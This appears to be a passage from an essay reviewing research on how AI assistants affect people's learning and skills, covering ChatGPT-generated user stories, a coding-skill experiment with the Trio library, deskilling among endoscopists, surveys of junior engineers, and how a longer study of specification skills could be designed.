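Teachers could give students generated user stories as examples if the stories were good. In *Evaluating Generative Artificial Intelligence for Teaching User Stories*, Marcos, Rodriguez and Garrido (2026) tested how much context ChatGPT needs to write good ones. They used exercises from an Argentine university course and compared ChatGPT's stories with the instructors' solutions.

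| Context given to ChatGPT | What happened |
|---|---|
| The problem description only | Fragmented stories with incomplete acceptance criteria |
| Description and theory, including INVEST | Better organisation, but duplicates, wrong roles and invented constraints |
| Description and solved examples | A style close to the instructors', but with gaps in the logic |
| Description, theory and examples | The closest match, but with redundant stories and more invented business rules |

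More context therefore helped with structure but made invented rules more common. Theory and solved examples add no facts about the new problem, so the model may invent details to match the examples. The trend is tentative because Marcos and colleagues judged the stories by hand and used five problems for the first two set-ups but only three for the others.

With all four levels of context, ChatGPT also failed to require a check that the user was logged in before a sensitive action. The problem description for at least one exercise had explicitly included this requirement.

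The researchers suggest that students could look for such mistakes in class. That would be good practice at spotting gaps, and probably more useful than studying a perfect example. But a beginner who doesn't know that the login check should be there may learn to leave it out, so the instructor would have to know where the errors are and discuss them afterwards. No students took part in the study, so it is not yet known whether the exercise works.

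### Evidence from coding: learning a new library

The best-known experiment on learning at work concerns coding, not specifications. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied developers learning Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several jobs at once. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, describes the 52 participants as mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for more than a year, but none knew Trio.

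The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two small features and then took a quiz without AI. They knew in advance about the quiz, but the instructions also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, although some summaries call it 17%. It was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

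People without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them, which the researchers suspect is how they learned to find errors. Something similar may happen with specifications. A junior analyst who writes a vague criterion gets an annoyed question from a developer and probably remembers it, but nobody asks that question when a model writes a precise criterion with a guessed number.

### Which ways of using AI preserved learning?

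Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group into six patterns.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
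| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest scores had generated the code with AI and then made sure they understood it, so generating code didn't in itself prevent learning.

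However, participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. People who ask about concepts may simply be better at learning libraries, and might have scored well above 69% without AI. The table suggests some sensible ways to use a model, but it doesn't prove that a person who changes how they use one will learn more.

A beginner who handed over the work on the password feature would paste in the meeting notes and ask for finished stories. They could instead ask the model what people often forget when they specify password resets, and then write the stories themselves. Or they could have the model write a draft and go through it, asking what each criterion is for and which ones the notes support. This would take longer, but the beginner would at least have to think about the 30 minutes.

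### Objections to the coding experiment

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a response to the paper, software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand over a whole task, but points out that about half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping generated code by hand. Without these people, the AI group was 25% faster. The study's assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which was already old at the time. Current agents do far more of the work, so they would probably save more time. People could then have even less to learn from, unless they ask the agent to explain what it did.

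Goedecke also argues that people who finish more tasks get more chances to learn. Someone who learns three quarters as much from each task needs to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. This is possible with a fast agent, but the extra tasks only make up the difference if each one teaches something new. An analyst who approves 40 similar stories instead of writing 30 may learn very little from the last ten.

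The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that results may differ for tasks other than coding.

Some evidence suggests that unrestricted AI use can leave people less able to maintain their work later. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study by Sankaranarayanan that compared unrestricted AI use with more structured help. Both groups were equally productive while building the software, but when they later had to maintain code without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the other group. Specifications need maintenance too, and somebody who never understood why the reset link works only once will struggle to decide whether a new feature may change that.

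Experiments outside software have produced both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which those who practised maths with GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on an exam than those who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In another trial, with 120 participants, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But in a third, with 211 participants, access to an assistant improved unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The improvement was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

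These trials make it hard to argue that using a model always damages learning. But they don't show exactly what protects learning, because none of them randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. For example, a student with a tutor that gives only hints can still wait passively for the next one.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew Trio beforehand, so they studied failure to learn a skill. The clearest example of possible skill loss comes from medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a report for *Nature*, describes a study of endoscopists in Poland, who examine the inside of the body with flexible probes. Each had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They then got an AI system that points out adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, but could use it only on some days.

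The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the three months after. That is a large fall for experienced specialists in such a short time. But the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. One of the researchers told *Nature* that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

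The fall may also be due more to reduced attention than to lost skill. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. If so, their detection rate might recover after a few weeks without the system, whereas a forgotten skill would take longer to relearn.

Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. When the company removed the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This study is more relevant to office work, though it involved a much longer period.

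Neither case applies easily to specifications. An endoscopist repeatedly looks for the same kind of growth, while an analyst looks for a different omission each time. Analysts who still talk to customers and leave only the writing to a model also keep getting practice. Those who stop talking to customers too seem more likely to lose their skills, but nobody has tested them.

### What early-career engineers report

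*Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 75 people with up to two years' experience, recruited through Prolific. Participants had to use language models at work to qualify, and 58 (77.3%) used them daily. They mostly described coding, testing and debugging, and requirements work didn't appear as a separate category.

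Asked which skills they rely on to use the models well, 44 respondents mentioned critical thinking, 42 mentioned communication, which included explaining a problem clearly to the model, and 27 mentioned checking the output. One participant relied mainly on "the ability to describe problem clearly (as well as specifications)". These are close to the skills of a good requirements engineer, but the survey doesn't show how good the respondents are at them, and a beginner may value critical thinking without applying it well.

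Many respondents had to learn about language models at work. Forty-one either said their university courses had covered the models little, not at all or in a highly theoretical way, or left the question blank. Some had studied before the models were widely available, so the figure is weak evidence about current courses.

Thirty-five respondents described steps such as giving the model context and reviewing or testing its answer. Only three used models mainly to support their own learning, for example by trying a task first and asking about the error if they got stuck. In the Trio experiment, the people who asked only about concepts worked in a similar way. If most young engineers use models to get tasks done, they may miss some of the benefits that people who ask for explanations get.

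### Practitioners' worries about skill erosion

*Coding with AI* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) analysed 57 YouTube videos in which experienced practitioners discussed AI in software development. The speakers worried that developers who write less code will become worse at solving problems and less confident in their own reasoning. They were especially concerned about beginners. Engineers normally start with small functions and work up to whole systems, but AI now does many of the small jobs.

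Chang and colleagues call this the "paradox of skill development". People need skill to judge the AI's output, but one speaker said "you only become good with enough practice". Many speakers also thought that asking the right question now matters more than producing answers, but the researchers doubt that developers can learn to ask it without first building basic skills. The paper is about programming, but an analyst who has never had to work out what a user story is missing could have the same problem.

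These are opinions, and the speakers didn't test anyone. The researchers also chose videos partly for their novelty and the speaker's authority, which may have favoured striking claims by well-known people. Still, the argument about beginners is plausible and consistent with the quiz results for people learning Trio.

This question concerns interns and junior developers most, but *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) notes that few interview-based studies focus on them at work, because most researchers have studied students or established professionals.

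### Are skills shifting instead of disappearing?

The opposing view is that engineers are moving to more valuable work. As agents write more of the code, somebody has to specify what they should build, so specification could become a central skill. The practitioners in the YouTube videos described a similar shift from writing code to writing specifications and reviewing the results. Engineers who once left requirements to others may now get more practice at writing them.

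Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence for this view in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*. In August 2026, they asked Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. In 36.9% of them, developers described work that had been out of reach or impractical, in some cases because they lacked the knowledge. In another 12.4%, they described new kinds of work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them.

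Some developers also put their own judgment into specifications and success criteria for the agents. This could help them practise writing precisely, because they have to spell out things they normally just know. An experienced analyst at the shop might write down that business customers often lose access to old addresses. The agent could then take this into account, and a junior colleague could learn it from the same document.

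The survey asked only about gains, so it can't show whether developers also lost anything. Even then, 45% of answers were about doing familiar work faster. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and only 8.9% of invited developers responded. Choudhuri and colleagues themselves warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge.

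Drafting with a model can also help people understand what they want and notice what they haven't decided, as participants told both Mircea and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues. This helps with the current document, but it's unclear whether it makes people better at specifying the next feature. They may learn to spot open decisions themselves or to wait for the model to bring them up.

A model could also help engineers practise some of the skills that relying on it may weaken. In one trial that Fan reviews, 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved considerably. A junior analyst could similarly interview a model that plays a locked-out customer, then get feedback on the questions. The trial didn't cover requirements interviews, but those also depend on listening and asking good questions.

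Some skills may not be worth keeping. Few people would miss being able to put 50 requirements into the "As a [role]" template by hand. GPS has made people worse at finding their way, as Lenharo notes, and most of them seem happy with the trade. Goedecke writes that companies pay engineers to deliver working software, not to learn, so future engineers may need to set aside time to study, as doctors do.

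Engineers can safely lose a skill if the tool does the job reliably and people notice when it fails. Formatting user stories meets both conditions fairly well. Knowing when to call customers meets neither, because the model may never suggest a call and nothing in the draft shows that one didn't happen. Precise writing is in between, because a model can replace a vague "it" with the right noun, but the reader still has to know which noun is right.

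### What would a study over months have to measure?

Following engineers for several months isn't enough to show whether their skills have changed if researchers only ask how they feel about their work. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Most (82%) said they spent less time writing code, and their work shifted towards directing and checking AI. The survey also included questions about skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers. Even if it did, engineers' impressions of their own skills could be wrong.

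Fan argues that a proper study has to test people without AI, both at the start and after a delay, and include new problems as well as familiar ones. For specifications, the tests could look like this:

| Skill | Possible test without a model |
|---|---|
| Asking the right questions | Interview an actor who mentions the old mailboxes only when asked about access to email |
| Spotting gaps and conflicts | Find omissions and contradictions that researchers have planted in a specification |
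| Writing precisely | Write acceptance criteria, which testers then turn into tests without asking for clarification |
| Knowing the domain | Predict what will happen to different customers in unusual cases |

Researchers could randomly assign some people to start from a model's draft, some to write first and get the model's comments afterwards, and some to work without it. They would need to record what people did, since someone in the second group might write two careless lines and rely on the model for the rest. Beginners and experts should take part in separate groups, because an average across both could hide a loss in one. A second test after a few weeks without the model would help distinguish forgotten skills from lower effort.

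The study would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. Fan expects effects outside the laboratory to be small, perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and recommends samples in the thousands. Even a simple comparison of two groups would need about 400 people per group to detect an effect of 0.2. Few companies have that many analysts, and fewer would ask a third of them to give up language models for six months. Universities could run a smaller version over a semester, but it would cover only beginners.

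Participants should also do some tasks with a model, because that's how they will normally work. These tasks should require facts that aren't in the notes, such as the mergers among the shop's customers. Someone who has become slower at writing stories by hand, but still asks about those customers, has lost little that the shop needs.
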